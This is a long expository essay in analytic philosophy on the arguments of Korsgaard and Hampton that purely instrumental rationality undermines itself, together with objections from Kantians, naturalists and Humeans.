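# Self-undermining arguments against purely instrumental rationality

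## Means, ends and the view that reason is only instrumental

Practical reason is the capacity to settle, by reflection, what to do. In practical reasoning, a person weighs considerations for and against an action, much as in theoretical reasoning she weighs evidence for and against a claim (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024, *Practical Reason*). Philosophers disagree about the scope of practical reason. Almost all of them accept that someone who has a goal and knows what achieving it requires makes a mistake if she keeps the goal and does nothing about it. Many, called instrumentalists, accept nothing beyond that. They hold that people can reason well or badly about how to achieve their goals, but that no reasoning could show them that they ought to have different goals.

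Instrumentalism has a large following in philosophy and the social sciences, partly because it seems to assume so little. An economist can explain people's behavior by their preferences without assuming any facts about which preferences they ought to have. Jean Hampton's *The Authority of Reason* (1998) addresses opponents who believe that a scientific account of the world has no place for reasons whose authority is independent of what people happen to desire. Instrumentalism also matters for ethics. If practical reason concerns only means, a person can refuse to act morally without being irrational when acting morally would serve none of her ends.

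In the 1990s, two American philosophers argued that instrumentalism undermines itself: Hampton, and Christine Korsgaard in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). Both granted the instrumentalist's one norm, that we should take the means to our ends, and asked what would have to be true for it to bind anyone. Korsgaard concluded that there can be no requirement on means unless there are also requirements on ends. Hampton concluded that the norm has an authority that does not come from any desire.

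### Ends, means and the norm that connects them

An end is what an agent aims at. Some philosophers use the word for an action, such as lighting a room, and others for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. A means is whatever helps to bring the end about, whether by causing it or in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also counts playing one measure as a means to playing the sonata, and registering for a conference as a means to attending it.

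The instrumental principle requires us to take the means we believe necessary to our ends. Instrumentalism is the view that this principle is the only requirement of practical reason. In *Instrumentalism*, Christoph Fehige describes it as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends cannot.

The principle needs careful wording. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2009) starts with the cruder claim that anyone who desires an end ought to do whatever is a means to it, then corrects that claim step by step.

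- **Belief.** A person who has no idea that some action would serve her end is not irrational for leaving it undone. What counts is what she believes about the means.
- **Necessity.** Many ends have several possible means, and nobody could sensibly take them all. Someone who can reach Alaska by air or by sea has to do one or the other, and it is this either-or that is necessary.
- **Trying.** If she sets out to act and falls over because her shoelaces are tied together, she may be clumsy, but her reasoning is in order. The principle governs what she tries to do.
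- **Time.** A new student who intends to earn a doctorate will one day have to submit the final paperwork, but she need not intend that now if she can trust herself to intend it when the day comes.

On most accounts, desiring something is not enough to make it one's end. People can coherently want an expensive car without wanting the kind of job that would pay for one. Finlay describes a man who values world peace and comes to believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. He despairs of peace but still values it, and he is under no rational pressure either to start killing or to stop caring.

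A person can desire something without being committed to it. According to Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), to will something is to set yourself to bring it about, which already involves using means. Finlay finds Kant's term "willing" vague. It could mean deciding, which is over in a moment, or the exertion that goes into acting. But someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow makes no such exertion while she sleeps. What lasts from the decision until the morning is usually called an intention, and most recent writers state the instrumental principle in terms of intending an end. Some Humeans prefer to speak of what a person values for its own sake. The choice affects when an agent counts as having an end, and she can fail to pursue an end only if she has it.

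### Mistakes and failures

A woman has a bad tooth. She wants to keep it and has decided to do so. She knows that she will lose it unless a dentist treats it by Friday, and she has the money and a free afternoon. Friday comes and she does not go, although she has not changed her mind about keeping the tooth.

If the description is accurate, she has violated the instrumental principle. She would not have violated it if she had thought oil of cloves would cure the tooth, because her mistake would have been about dentistry. Nor would she have violated it if she had decided on Thursday that the tooth was not worth the drill, because she would have given up the end and no longer needed the means. The same is true if she had only ever vaguely wished to have good teeth at seventy. In every version a neighbour would see a woman staying at home, but whether she is irrational depends on facts about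 her mind that this behaviour does not settle.

The version with the oil of cloves is a case of mistake rather than practical irrationality. Korsgaard illustrates the difference with someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it to be vodka. He does the wrong thing, but his action makes perfect sense given what he believes. The fault is in his factual judgement rather than his will, so he will put the glass down once someone tells him what is in it. The woman with the tooth has no false belief to correct, and she already knows the relevant facts about teeth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an even simpler example from John Broome, in which a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, but sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him.

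The woman with the tooth acts out of line with an end she has and a belief she holds, whatever she thinks of the end. This kind of failure need not be akrasia, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what it is best to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter's example of akrasia is a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. The woman may have formed no judgement about what would be best.

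### Hume and Kant

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that only mistaken beliefs can conflict with reason, which he takes to be the discovery of truth and falsehood. Beliefs can conflict with reason because they represent the world and may misrepresent it, but passions, his word for desires and emotions, represent nothing. A man's anger no more represents something else than his thirst or his height does. So no passion can be contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume extends the point to volitions and actions.

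Hume allows two loose senses in which people call a passion unreasonable. A man may fear something that does not exist, or he may choose means insufficient for his end because he has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable. Hume also supposes that desire follows the correction of the judgement without resistance. For example, a man who is convinced that a fruit does not taste as he imagined stops longing for it. This is the background to Hume's remark that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions".

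On this account the woman with the tooth has done nothing contrary to reason, since all her beliefs are true. That is awkward for anyone who sees Hume as the founder of instrumentalism, and several scholars, including Hampton and Korsgaard, have concluded that he was instead a sceptic about practical reason, who rejected the norm of taking the means to one's ends along with every other. Kieran Setiya has disputed that reading. "Humean" is now used more loosely for anyone who holds that reasons for action depend on the agent's desires or other contingent attitudes. Many Humeans in this sense do accept the instrumental principle.

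Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the principle in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, insofar as reason has decisive influence on what he does. Kant thought this was analytic, or true by virtue of the concepts in it, because to will something as my own effect is already to think of myself as its cause, and so as using means. Later readers usually add that the agent must believe the means to be necessary, for the reason Finlay gives.

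Kant used the proposition to explain hypothetical imperatives, one of his two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative prescribes an action as a means to something the agent wills, so it stops applying if she gives up that end. The other kind, a categorical imperative, prescribes an action as necessary in itself, whatever ends she has. Hypothetical imperatives apply whether or not the end is good. Kant remarks that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth insofar as each achieves its purpose.

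### The violation condition

Kant's clause about the influence of reason allows for people who will an end but fail to will the means, because reason does not govern them at that moment. Without the clause, his proposition would say that whoever wills an end always wills the means. It would then follow that the woman who stays away from the dentist did not will to keep her tooth, and that everyone else who ever seemed to neglect the means to an end did not will that end.

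Kant held that all imperatives contain an "ought", which makes sense only for a will that does not always do what it recognises as good. "Ought" would not apply to a holy will, such as God's, because it would act well of its own accord. Korsgaard and Finlay both adopt this idea, the violation condition: a principle can guide or bind someone only if she could fail to conform to it.

Korsgaard explains why with the example of a visit to the dentist. Suppose that people always take the means to their ends once they see what the means are. "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be only a prediction that you would be moved to go if you understood what the visit would do for you. It would resemble the remark that a colleague who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he is not home, the prediction was wrong, but he has broken no rule. Even a reliable pattern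 of behaviour lacks normative authority, the standing of a requirement that an agent ought to obey. Korsgaard observes that if we could predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, we would not conclude that they ought to.

Finlay's condition for a norm requires only that acting otherwise be logically possible, so a principle can meet it even if nobody ever breaks it. A woman who has never missed an appointment satisfies the condition if we can coherently describe her as still having the end of keeping an appointment, knowing that she must leave home to do so, and staying at home.

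### Two charges against instrumentalism

The charge about failure is that instrumentalism does not allow such a description. On this argument, if practical reason has no bearing on which ends the woman should have, then only what she in fact pursues determines what her ends are, and she cannot fall short of them. The instrumental principle could then never be violated, so by the violation condition it would not be a norm. This reasoning underlies Korsgaard's claim that a requirement on means needs a requirement on ends.

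Hampton's charge about authority starts from the observation that the instrumental principle applies to the woman whatever she desires. Whether she cares about her tooth, her garden or only gin, she ought to take the means to what she wants. The principle's authority therefore does not seem to come from any of those desires. So the one norm in the instrumentalist's theory is not itself instrumental, and a Humean who traces all authority to desire has made an exception for it.

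Critics of instrumentalism often make both charges together, but neither depends on the other. Suppose Humeans could fully explain the principle's authority, perhaps because evolution gave every human being a standing desire to take the means to her ends, and a norm needs no authority beyond such a desire. (Finlay mentions this proposal but doubts it, because the desire would be contingent.) The charge about failure would still stand. If staying at home simply shows that keeping the tooth was not the woman's end, she has no way to violate the principle, whatever its authority.

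Suppose instead that her intention is a definite state of mind, as real as her belief about the dentist, and that on Friday evening she still has both. She has clearly failed to do what the principle requires, so the charge about failure no longer holds. But this leaves open why she ought to have gone. If the answer does not depend on some desire of hers, the Humean is left with an authority that his theory cannot explain.

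The charges would also have different consequences. If the charge about failure is sound, instrumentalists do not have even a single norm, and anyone who wants to keep the instrumental principle must add something to it, as Korsgaard does with norms for ends. The charge about authority, taken alone, would refute the Humean thesis that all authority comes from desire. It would not refute the claim that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason, because a philosopher could consistently believe that exactly one rational demand, the demand to take the means, holds independently of desire. That philosopher would then have to explain why there is only one. Finlay reports that rationalists press this point, arguing that someone who has admitted one command of pure reason has no principled ground for doubting that there could be others.

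## Korsgaard's argument that a requirement on means needs a requirement on ends

Most philosophers accept the instrumental principle without asking why it binds us. They argue about whether practical reason requires anything more, such as prudence or morality. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard examines two traditional accounts of why the principle binds us. Empiricists, who usually draw on Hume, point to the effect that beliefs about means have on people's motives. She argues that they cannot explain how the principle guides anyone. Rationalists treat the principle as a truth that people can recognise and then follow, which she thinks leaves them unable to explain how it motivates anyone. Her own view, drawn from Kant, is that the principle's authority comes from autonomy, an agent's capacity to govern herself by laws she gives herself.

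Her argument that instrumentalism is incoherent runs through a long discussion of Hume and Kant. Its main steps are roughly these:

1. The instrumental principle is a requirement only if someone can have an end, know the necessary means to it and still fail to take them.
2. If a person's end is whatever moves her most strongly, nobody can fail in this way.
3. So if the principle is a requirement, a person's end must be something other than whatever moves her most strongly.
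4. What makes something her end, rather than something that merely moves her, is its normative standing for her. She takes herself to have a reason to pursue it.
5. So the principle binds only people whose ends have normative standing for them.
6. Ends can have that standing only if reason requires us to adopt certain ends.
7. So the instrumental principle cannot be the only requirement of practical reason.

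The opening premise is the violation condition. Korsgaard's examples support the next two steps, and most of the controversy is about what follows them.

### Howard and the roller coaster

In Korsgaard's example, Howard is in his thirties and will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has no secret wish to die young, and he would have the treatment if not for this horror. Most of us would call his refusal irrational, but it is hard to see what an instrumentalist could mean by that.

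Howard has made no factual mistake, since he knows what the injections would do for him. If his end is whatever moves him most strongly, then his end is to avoid the needle, and staying away from the clinic is an excellent means to it. An instrumentalist can't consistently reply that Howard ought to care more about twenty or thirty years of life than about a few injections, because that is a claim about which ends to prefer, and instrumentalists hold that reason supports no such claims. Korsgaard blames the way empiricists identify ends. They take a person's end to be what she wants most and her conduct to show what that is, so on their view she is pursuing her end whatever she does.

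A Humean could reply that Howard has other desires, most of which he can satisfy only if he is alive, and that these give him a reason to get rid of his horror, perhaps through therapy. They do, but the difficulty remains. Suppose Howard knows that therapy would work and avoids that too. If his end is whatever moves him most strongly, then avoiding therapy is also his end.

Korsgaard's other case is a woman who wants to ride a roller coaster but gets frightened and walks away. In Howard's case a life is at stake, so we may suspect that we are really criticising his choice of ends. But nobody thinks that people ought to ride roller coasters, so if the woman has done anything irrational, it can only be that she failed to do what she had set out to do.

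Like the woman who stayed away from the dentist, she may have given up her end, deciding up close that the ride was not worth the terror. Or she may still have been set on riding when fear got the better of her, and only then did she violate the instrumental principle. An account on which her end is simply the motive that wins cannot tell these cases apart, because in both of them fear won. (Finlay, who doubts that there is an instrumental norm at all, does not accept that she breaks one.)

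A related difficulty is how to word the instrumental principle. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant against Korsgaard, quotes two versions from her discussion of Hume. On the first, if you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. Korsgaard objects that this derives a reason from a mere fact about what you are going to do. On the second, if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This avoids the objection, but the instrumentalist must then explain where the reason for the end comes from. If it comes from a further end, the same question arises about that end. If he answers that desiring something is a reason to pursue it, he has accepted a principle that is not about means, so he can no longer claim that the instrumental principle is the only one.

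### Whether maximum satisfaction is a neutral aim

It seems easy to criticise Howard without leaving instrumentalism. He is giving up the satisfaction of many desires later to satisfy one now. If practical reason directs us to satisfy our desires as fully as possible, he is irrational. Many philosophers and social scientists think that it does, and that this is all instrumentalism means.

Korsgaard attacks this idea in *The Myth of Egoism*. Under what she calls the egoistic principle, each person should maximise the satisfaction of her own desires and interests. The instrumental principle does not direct anyone to pursue this maximum, still less to prefer it to some particular thing she wants. Defenders reply that the maximum is only the fullest realisation of the ends a person already has, not an extra end. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that the sum of everyone's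 happiness is desirable because each person desires his own happiness. A person might have to sacrifice his own happiness to make the sum as large as possible, so desiring his own happiness does not mean he desires the sum. Similarly, Howard may have to do the thing he dreads in order to satisfy as many of his desires as possible, and defenders need an argument to show that he should.

One could deny the conflict by claiming that people "really" want only what is consistent with their happiness. On this view, a heroin addict does not really want heroin, just as the man in the earlier example did not really want a glass of vinegar. Korsgaard finds this psychological claim "not only false but hilarious." If it were true, the egoistic principle also could not guide anyone. An addict who took heroin would have to believe that taking it was consistent with his happiness, so he would be mistaken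 but would not have violated the principle. "You ought to stop" would be only a prediction, like the remark about the dentist.

Korsgaard thinks the egoist also gets the order of events wrong in saying that the addiction clouds the addict's judgement and he then acts on the resulting false belief. She thinks it more likely that he understands his reason to refuse the drug, but the addiction makes it hard or impossible for him to act on it. If he tells himself that just this once will do no harm, he is hiding a failure of self-control from himself. Howard could do the same by deciding, on the morning of his appointment, that doctors exaggerate.

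An egoist can give up the claim about what people really want and make a claim about what is good for them instead. Korsgaard uses the phrase "maximum compossible set" for the desired things that a person could have together and that would give her the most satisfaction. The egoist can say that only the things in this set are good for her. People can then violate the egoistic principle, because they sometimes want things outside the set. But the egoist can no longer explain why the set is good. If he says that satisfying any desire is good, then satisfying an addict's desire for heroin is good too. The addict may agree that abstaining would bring him more satisfaction overall and still ask why that is a reason to give up this satisfaction. If the egoist says instead that the set is good because people desire happiness, then happiness is only one of the things they desire. He can only assert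 that a person's good is the maximum. Korsgaard calls this dogmatism and says that, like every dogmatic position, it is logically unassailable.

She also argues that there is no neutral quantity to maximise. She retells a story that John Rawls used in his classes, about a man leaving for a war in which he may die. The devil lets him choose whether his family will thrive while he hears that they are miserable, or be miserable while he hears that they are thriving. He will not remember choosing. If he were after the pleasure of believing his desires satisfied, he would choose the good news. But he loves his family, so he should choose their actual welfare.

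The egoist's concern, then, is whether the things he wants actually come about. But nobody thinks it rational to satisfy the largest number of desires regardless of how much they matter, so he needs a way to weigh them. If he weighs each project by how good a reason there is to promote it, he is simply working out what there is most reason to do, which need not involve maximising anything and is not especially egoistic. He could instead weigh each desire by how badly the person wants its object, but that means adopting a particular theory of the good, which Korsgaard traces to the eighteenth-century British empiricists. In her view, talk of "preferences" does not help, because a ranking of preferences either reflects how strongly someone desires various things or already settles which of them that person ought to pursue first.

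So an instrumentalist who criticises Howard for failing to maximise his own satisfaction has added a requirement on ends. Many instrumentalists would refuse to add it, but they would then have to find another way to describe Howard as failing to pursue an end he has.

### Why the principle cannot simply be a truth

A rationalist does not have this problem, because he thinks it is true that people ought to take the means to their ends, whether or not anyone ever does. Howard can ignore this truth, as he can ignore truths about medicine.

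Korsgaard objects that a truth must be applied before it affects what anyone does. Suppose the woman at the roller coaster intends to ride, knows that she must get into the car to do so, and knows that people ought to take the means to their ends. Something must still take her from knowing these things to getting into the car. If the rationalist adds that people ought to do what they know they ought to do, she has to apply that truth too. The instrumental principle can guide her only if it describes how she gets from her end to her action, rather than being another truth she knows.

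Korsgaard makes the same point about logic in *The Myth of Egoism*. A person might believe that P, that if P then Q, and that Q, without noticing the connection. Her belief in Q is logical only if she reached it by putting the other two beliefs together. Even if those two beliefs had caused the third, she would not have reasoned her way to it unless she had put them together herself.

Korsgaard finds traces of the rationalist picture in Kant's *Groundwork*. She sets out his argument there as a syllogism: whoever wills the end wills the means insofar as he is rational; I will the end, so insofar as I am rational I will the means; therefore I ought to will the means. The last step goes from what rational people do to what I ought to do, so it assumes that I ought to be like them. The "ought" becomes a demand to imitate more perfect beings, who are not themselves guided by any norm, and the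 argument does not explain why anyone should obey that demand.

Rationalists can reasonably reply that a rational person is moved to do something by recognizing that she ought to do it, with no further premise in between. *The practical turn in ethical theory* develops a realist response to Korsgaard's challenge, alongside objections to her own position. Her position also faces a regress, as Korsgaard admits in *The Myth of Egoism*. If reasoning is something we do, rather than something that merely happens in us, we seem to need a deeper kind of activity to explain how we do it. She thinks Kant can stop the regress, because on his view the principles of reason describe what it is for a person to determine herself to act. But this depends on a strong version of the Kantian account, which she declines to defend in that lecture. If that version fails, her theory has much the same trouble as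 the rationalist's.

### From normative standing to required ends

In Korsgaard's account, to will an end is to prescribe it to yourself together with the means it requires. If Howard wills to live past fifty, he has prescribed the injections to himself, and his horror of them stops him from doing what he has prescribed. His end therefore differs from his strongest motive, so he can fail to pursue it.

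But Korsgaard also writes that if you do not follow the instrumental principle, "you are not willing the end at all". If that were literally true, Howard's refusal would show that he did not will to live past fifty, and violating the principle would again be impossible. Korsgaard answers in a note to *The Myth of Egoism* that people can determine themselves partially and defectively. She compares this to speaking English, where a person can break a rule while recognisably trying to speak the language. If the only alternative to perfect English were not speaking English at all, its rules would never apply to anyone who broke them. Howard can likewise try to will his survival and partly fail. This answer is sensible, but it makes the case depend on a state of mind between fully willing an end and not having it. A Humean may ask why an ordinary intention, with no normative standing, could not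 be that state.

Korsgaard replies by appealing to what commitment demands. To stick to an end when she is bored, tired or afraid, a person must be able to tell herself why she should, and having wanted it yesterday is not enough. So the force of the instrumental principle seems to depend on her being able to regard the end as good, or as one she has a reason to pursue. The argument also connects with Korsgaard's theory of self-constitution, on which someone who dropped her ends at every contrary impulse would be no more than a heap of impulses. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that there is a distinct capacity for choice but questions whether choosing an end must involve endorsing it.

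Even if she is right about this, it is unclear how much she has proved, because she states her conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In one sentence near the end of the 1997 paper, she writes that hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones. She then allows that they may need only principles directing us to certain ends, "or anyway" only something that gives our ends normative status. Our own act of choosing those ends might be enough to do that.

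The abstract of Korsgaard's paper states that reason requires some ends, but the argument from Howard and the roller coaster supports at most a weaker conclusion, that anyone who wills an end must regard it as good. A woman who takes up the cello thinks it worth learning, and that may help her to practise when she would rather watch television. But she does not think that reason requires anyone, including her, to learn the cello. Her end has normative standing for her, although she could have taken up carpentry instead and been just as rational.

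Belief provides a parallel. To believe something is to regard it as true, so a person who regarded nothing as true would have no beliefs. This does not imply that there is a particular proposition everyone must believe, or that a person's beliefs are true. Similarly, a person may have to regard her ends as good to pursue them, even if she is wrong about all of them.

Korsgaard's explanation of how ends get their standing widens the gap. She argues that a person must treat the fact that she wills an end as a reason for it, but adds that "it's not exactly that there has to be a further reason". Willing the end "in a sense makes it good". If so, an instrumentalist can accept that ends have normative standing and say that people confer it by choosing them. He can still hold that reason requires only taking the means to the chosen ends.

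Korsgaard needs another argument to reach the strong conclusion. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012) reconstructs the one she gives. If a person's choice can make an end good, she must regard her own capacity for rational choice as the source of its value, and so she must value that capacity. Exercising it means giving herself laws, and Korsgaard thinks that someone who gives herself laws is already committed to the categorical imperative. Whether or not this argument succeeds, it relies on claims about agency and value that Howard's case does not support, so a reader could accept everything Korsgaard says about him and still reject it.

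Even the strong conclusion says only that there are no requirements on means unless there are requirements on ends. Someone who thinks that reason does not require any ends can infer that it does not require any means either. *Practical Nihilism* objects that Korsgaard reaches the conclusion that there must be requirements on ends by assuming that nobody could live with practical reason requiring nothing. If nihilism is a real option, as the paper argues, her argument is incomplete. It would show that instrumentalists must give up their position, but not that they must adopt a more Kantian one.

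### Objections from other Kantians

Some Kantians reject Korsgaard's conclusion without becoming nihilists. They think Kant explained how a requirement on means can exist by itself. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* illustrates his explanation with a person who has resolved to lose twenty pounds and believes that the only way is to give up chocolate. As long as she holds to her resolution, she cannot consistently refuse to give up chocolate. Because she craves it, she experiences giving it up as something she ought to do. Without any contrary urge, giving it up would still be necessary given her resolution, but she would not experience it as an "ought".

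This explanation includes no claim that losing weight is good or that anyone ought to do it. The paper therefore rejects Korsgaard's claim that a reason to take the means must come from a requirement on ends. It argues that the phrase "a reason to pursue an end" is ambiguous. An objective reason refers to some standard or norm. A subjective reason may be only that the person wants one thing more than another, even if she knows that what she wants is imprudent or wrong. A subjective reason for the end is enough to make the means necessary for her.

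Korsgaard could answer that wanting one thing more than another caused the problem in Howard's case. When the dieter eats the chocolate, she seems to want it more than she wants to lose weight. The Kantian explanation avoids this problem because it starts from her resolution rather than her strongest desire, and a resolution can survive a lapse. On this explanation, as on Korsgaard's own view, ends are not just whatever moves us most, but here they need no further authority. The "ought" comes only from the inconsistency of keeping a resolution while refusing to do what it requires. The explanation does at least allow that someone can fail to take the means to her end, though it is disputable whether inconsistency alone can explain why she ought to change course.

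The paper also rejects the philosopher Thomas Hill's suggestion that Kant held a general principle that people ought to will the necessary means to their ends. If Kant had relied on such a principle, he would have had to justify its "ought" as well. This objection is similar to Korsgaard's complaint against rationalists. The paper and Korsgaard both deny that a general truth about means would explain the requirement, but they disagree about whether a person's resolution alone can explain it.

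One of Kong's two objections to Korsgaard's reading of Kant is that it threatens a distinction Kant draws between imperatives. Kant holds that hypothetical imperatives are analytic but that the categorical imperative is synthetic, meaning that analysing its concepts is not enough to show that it is true. Korsgaard analyses the concept of a rational agent rather than the concept of willing an end, which is the one Kant analyses. Kong argues that if analysing the concept of a rational agent also yields the moral law, then the moral law is analytic too, and Kant's distinction is lost. As evidence Kong quotes Korsgaard's remark about imitating more perfect rational beings, though that remark seems to describe the account in the *Groundwork* that Korsgaard criticises.

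This objection matters more for Kant scholarship than for instrumentalism. Korsgaard says that Kant's treatment of instrumental imperatives in the *Groundwork* does not represent his mature view. Her argument could be sound even if it departs from that book.

Kong's other objection uses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has made it his end to kill someone. It sounds wrong to say that he therefore ought to take the means, and Kong suspects that Korsgaard ties instrumental reason to morality to avoid saying so. On her account, as Kong reads it, the Mafioso wills his principle of action as a universal law simply by acting on it, and so he must give up the killing. Kong thinks this weakens morality. Moral reasoning can overrule instrumental reasoning because it is a separate kind of reasoning with authority over people's purposes, and that authority is harder to see if every use of means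 already involves a moral commitment. Kant's remark that a poisoner's instructions can be as good for their purpose as a physician's supports Kong, since Kant judges the instructions without judging the purpose.

Kong proposes that instrumental reason gets its authority from standards of practical efficacy and accurate belief about the world. This proposal keeps instrumental reason independent of morality, but Howard is a difficult case for it. He already knows that the injections would save his life, so standards of efficacy alone would have to explain why he ought to have them.

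## Hampton's argument that the norm of taking means does not rest on desire

If standards of practical efficacy explain why Howard ought to have his injections, they apply to him whatever he wants. Hampton thought the same is true of the instrumental principle itself. Her opponents hoped to explain every reason for action by people's beliefs and desires, but she argued that the one principle they all relied on has authority that could not come from any desire.

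Hampton developed this argument in several articles and in *The Authority of Reason*, which she had not finished when she died in April 1996. According to the *Editor's Preface* (1998), she had significantly revised only the first three of the book's nine chapters. Two chapters of the draft exist only as sketches.

### Why hypothetical imperatives seemed harmless

Many naturalists, who believe that everything real belongs to the world that science studies, are suspicious of morality. If cruelty is wrong, people ought not to be cruel even when they would enjoy it and none of their desires counts against it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that an objective demand of this kind would be unlike anything else in the universe.

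Hypothetical imperatives do not seem to raise this problem. "If you want to keep that tooth, see a dentist" seems to involve only a desire and a causal fact about dentistry. Mackie wrote that "the oughtness is contingent upon the desire", a remark Hampton quoted in a 1995 article in *Hume Studies*. According to Persu's *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, Hampton thought that instrumentalism appeals to people because its imperatives seem reducible to beliefs and desires, which are natural phenomena.

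But a desire can determine whether a norm applies to someone without giving the norm its authority. British law requires drivers to keep left. The rule applies to a woman only if she drives, and she may drive only because she enjoys it, but the rule's authority still comes from the law and not from her enjoyment. Similarly, the instrumental principle requires a woman to visit the dentist only if she has an end that the visit would serve. It doesn't follow that her wish to keep her tooth gives the principle its authority.

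### The parity argument

The woman must take the means to her ends whether she cares about her teeth or takes up growing leeks instead, so the requirement does not seem to depend on any particular end.

A Humean might appeal to a standing desire to take the means to one's ends. Such a desire would be contingent, and it would not explain the principle. Suppose the woman ought to go to the dentist because going would satisfy her standing desire. The obvious reason she ought to do what would satisfy that desire is that people ought to take the means to what they want, which is the principle the desire was supposed to explain. Adding a third desire, to satisfy the second, would raise the same problem. James Dreier (1999), who reviewed *The Authority of Reason*, had used a similar regress, modelled on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, to defend a Humean view.

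The Humean could drop the standing desire and say that the wish to keep the tooth is enough by itself. Hampton replies, in a passage that Finlay quotes, that however much a hypothetical "ought" depends on a desire, "it is still not the same as a desire". The woman's wish to keep the tooth may be strong enough to get her to the dentist, or her fear of the drill may be stronger, but neither outcome settles whether she ought to go. If we say that she ought to, and that a rational person would go because she recognised this, we are saying that an objective authority, distinct from any desire, can move people to act. Defenders of categorical imperatives say the same about moral requirements.

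Hampton concludes that hypothetical and categorical imperatives have the same prescriptive force but differ in when they apply. A naturalist who rejects categorical imperatives because their authority is metaphysically strange must therefore reject hypothetical imperatives too.

This conclusion is conditional, so a naturalist can accept it and reject both. Hampton thought that Hume had done so, and that his view "defies common sense". Hume could still criticise the woman who stays at home as imprudent. But Hampton pointed out that imprudence is not the same as instrumental irrationality. Someone who spends her dentist's fee on gin may be imprudent although she has taken excellent means to her short-term goal. More importantly, in Hampton's view, calling someone irrational, unlike calling her imprudent, means saying that she has made a mistake. On this reading of Hume, the neighbours can disapprove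 of the woman but cannot say that she has reasoned badly.

Persu prefers Setiya's reading, on which Hume judges practical reasoning by virtues such as prudence and industry. A person without these virtues would reason badly, however efficiently she acted. That would give Hume a standard for practical reasoning, but an instrumentalist could not use it, because it depends on what a person pursues as well as how she pursues it.

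### What counts as natural

Hampton called the authority of the instrumental norm "mysterious" and the norm itself "metaphysically occult". She did not try to make moral authority seem less strange. In a note to *Naturalism and Moral Reasons*, Hampton (1995) agreed with moral sceptics that objectivist theories of ethics contain occult elements. She planned to show that scientific theories must contain the same elements.

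Hampton also complains that nobody has explained rigorously what is unscientific about objectivist ethics. Naturalists say they accept only what science allows. She observes that this could mean either whatever is consistent with science or only what science can explain. Moral requirements easily pass the first, weaker test, since no result in physics contradicts the claim that people ought to keep their promises. The instrumental principle seems to fail the second. Psychologists may be able to explain why people usually take the means to their ends, but not why they ought to.

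It is also unclear which science is supposed to set the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* takes from the first chapter of Hampton's book the dilemma that much of present science may turn out to be false, while we know too little about a completed science to say what it would exclude. The entry notes that a naturalist might resist this dilemma, for example by saying that people can have good grounds for doubting that ghosts exist without being able to define "natural".

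Hampton's parity argument holds even if he is right, because it does not depend on any particular definition. Hampton quotes Gilbert Harman's more specific complaint that the actual rightness or wrongness of a situation does not seem able to affect our perceptual apparatus. The same is true of the fact, if it is one, that the woman ought to see a dentist. Other people can observe her swollen jaw and hear her say that she wants to keep the tooth, but whether she ought to go makes no difference to what they see or hear. If this is a reason to reject moral requirements, it is also a reason to reject the instrumental one.

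It may even be a reason to reject some of the standards scientists use. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and one is much simpler. If scientists ought to prefer the simpler theory, they ought to do so even if they want the other one to be true. In her notes, Hampton mentions Hilary Putnam's observation that W. V. Quine relied on such a standard while arguing that there are facts but no values.

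### What parity could establish

Someone persuaded by Hampton might conclude that naturalism about reasons fails, that norms other than the instrumental principle are admissible, or that reason requires people to have particular ends. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but they need different amounts of support.

The form of naturalism about reasons that Hampton mainly attacks traces the authority of every reason to what people contingently desire. If the instrumental principle has authority that does not come from desire, this view is false. A naturalist can avoid that result by denying that the principle has any authority. He can also look for a natural source of authority other than desire, such as facts about what human beings need to live together. The parity argument does not directly refute this broader naturalism. But he would have to explain why such facts should bind someone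 who does not care about them, and this is much like the question he could not answer about the dentist.

Whether other norms become admissible depends on why the naturalist excluded them. If he rejected the duty to keep promises only because its authority would be independent of desire, he has to withdraw that objection once he accepts another norm with that kind of authority. But he might also think that the arguments for the duty are bad, or that people disagree too much about morality for any of them to know what it requires. Hampton has removed one reason for dismissing moral norms, but she would need a further argument to show that any of them is correct.

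This argument implies nothing about particular ends. A norm that everyone ought to collect stamps would also have authority independent of desire, and if that is no objection to the duty to keep promises, it is no objection to the stamp norm either. We reject the stamp norm because no reason supports it. To show that reason requires an end, Hampton would need to give a reason in favor of that end, which a comparison between kinds of authority cannot provide. A person could accept the whole parity argument and still think that someone who cares only about leeks is perfectly rational. So at most, the argument refutes desire-based naturalism and makes other norms admissible.

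### The comparison with deductive rules

*Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) replies to Hampton's articles that the instrumental norm is no more problematic than a rule of deductive inference. A man who believes that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday makes a mistake if he concludes that the shop is open, and hardly anyone thinks we need occult facts to say so. Perhaps the woman who intends to keep her tooth, knows that she must see a dentist and stays at home makes the same kind of mistake, and we don't need occult facts to say that either.

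The article defends the same comparison for motivation. Hampton had claimed that the instrumental norm can move people only in the nonnatural way that moral norms are supposed to. But there seems to be a natural explanation of how people who believe the premises of a simple argument come to believe its conclusion. They are disposed to put such beliefs together, and nobody supposes that the argument's validity exerts an extra force on their brains. People could be similarly disposed to form an intention to take the means when they have an end and a belief about how to achieve it.

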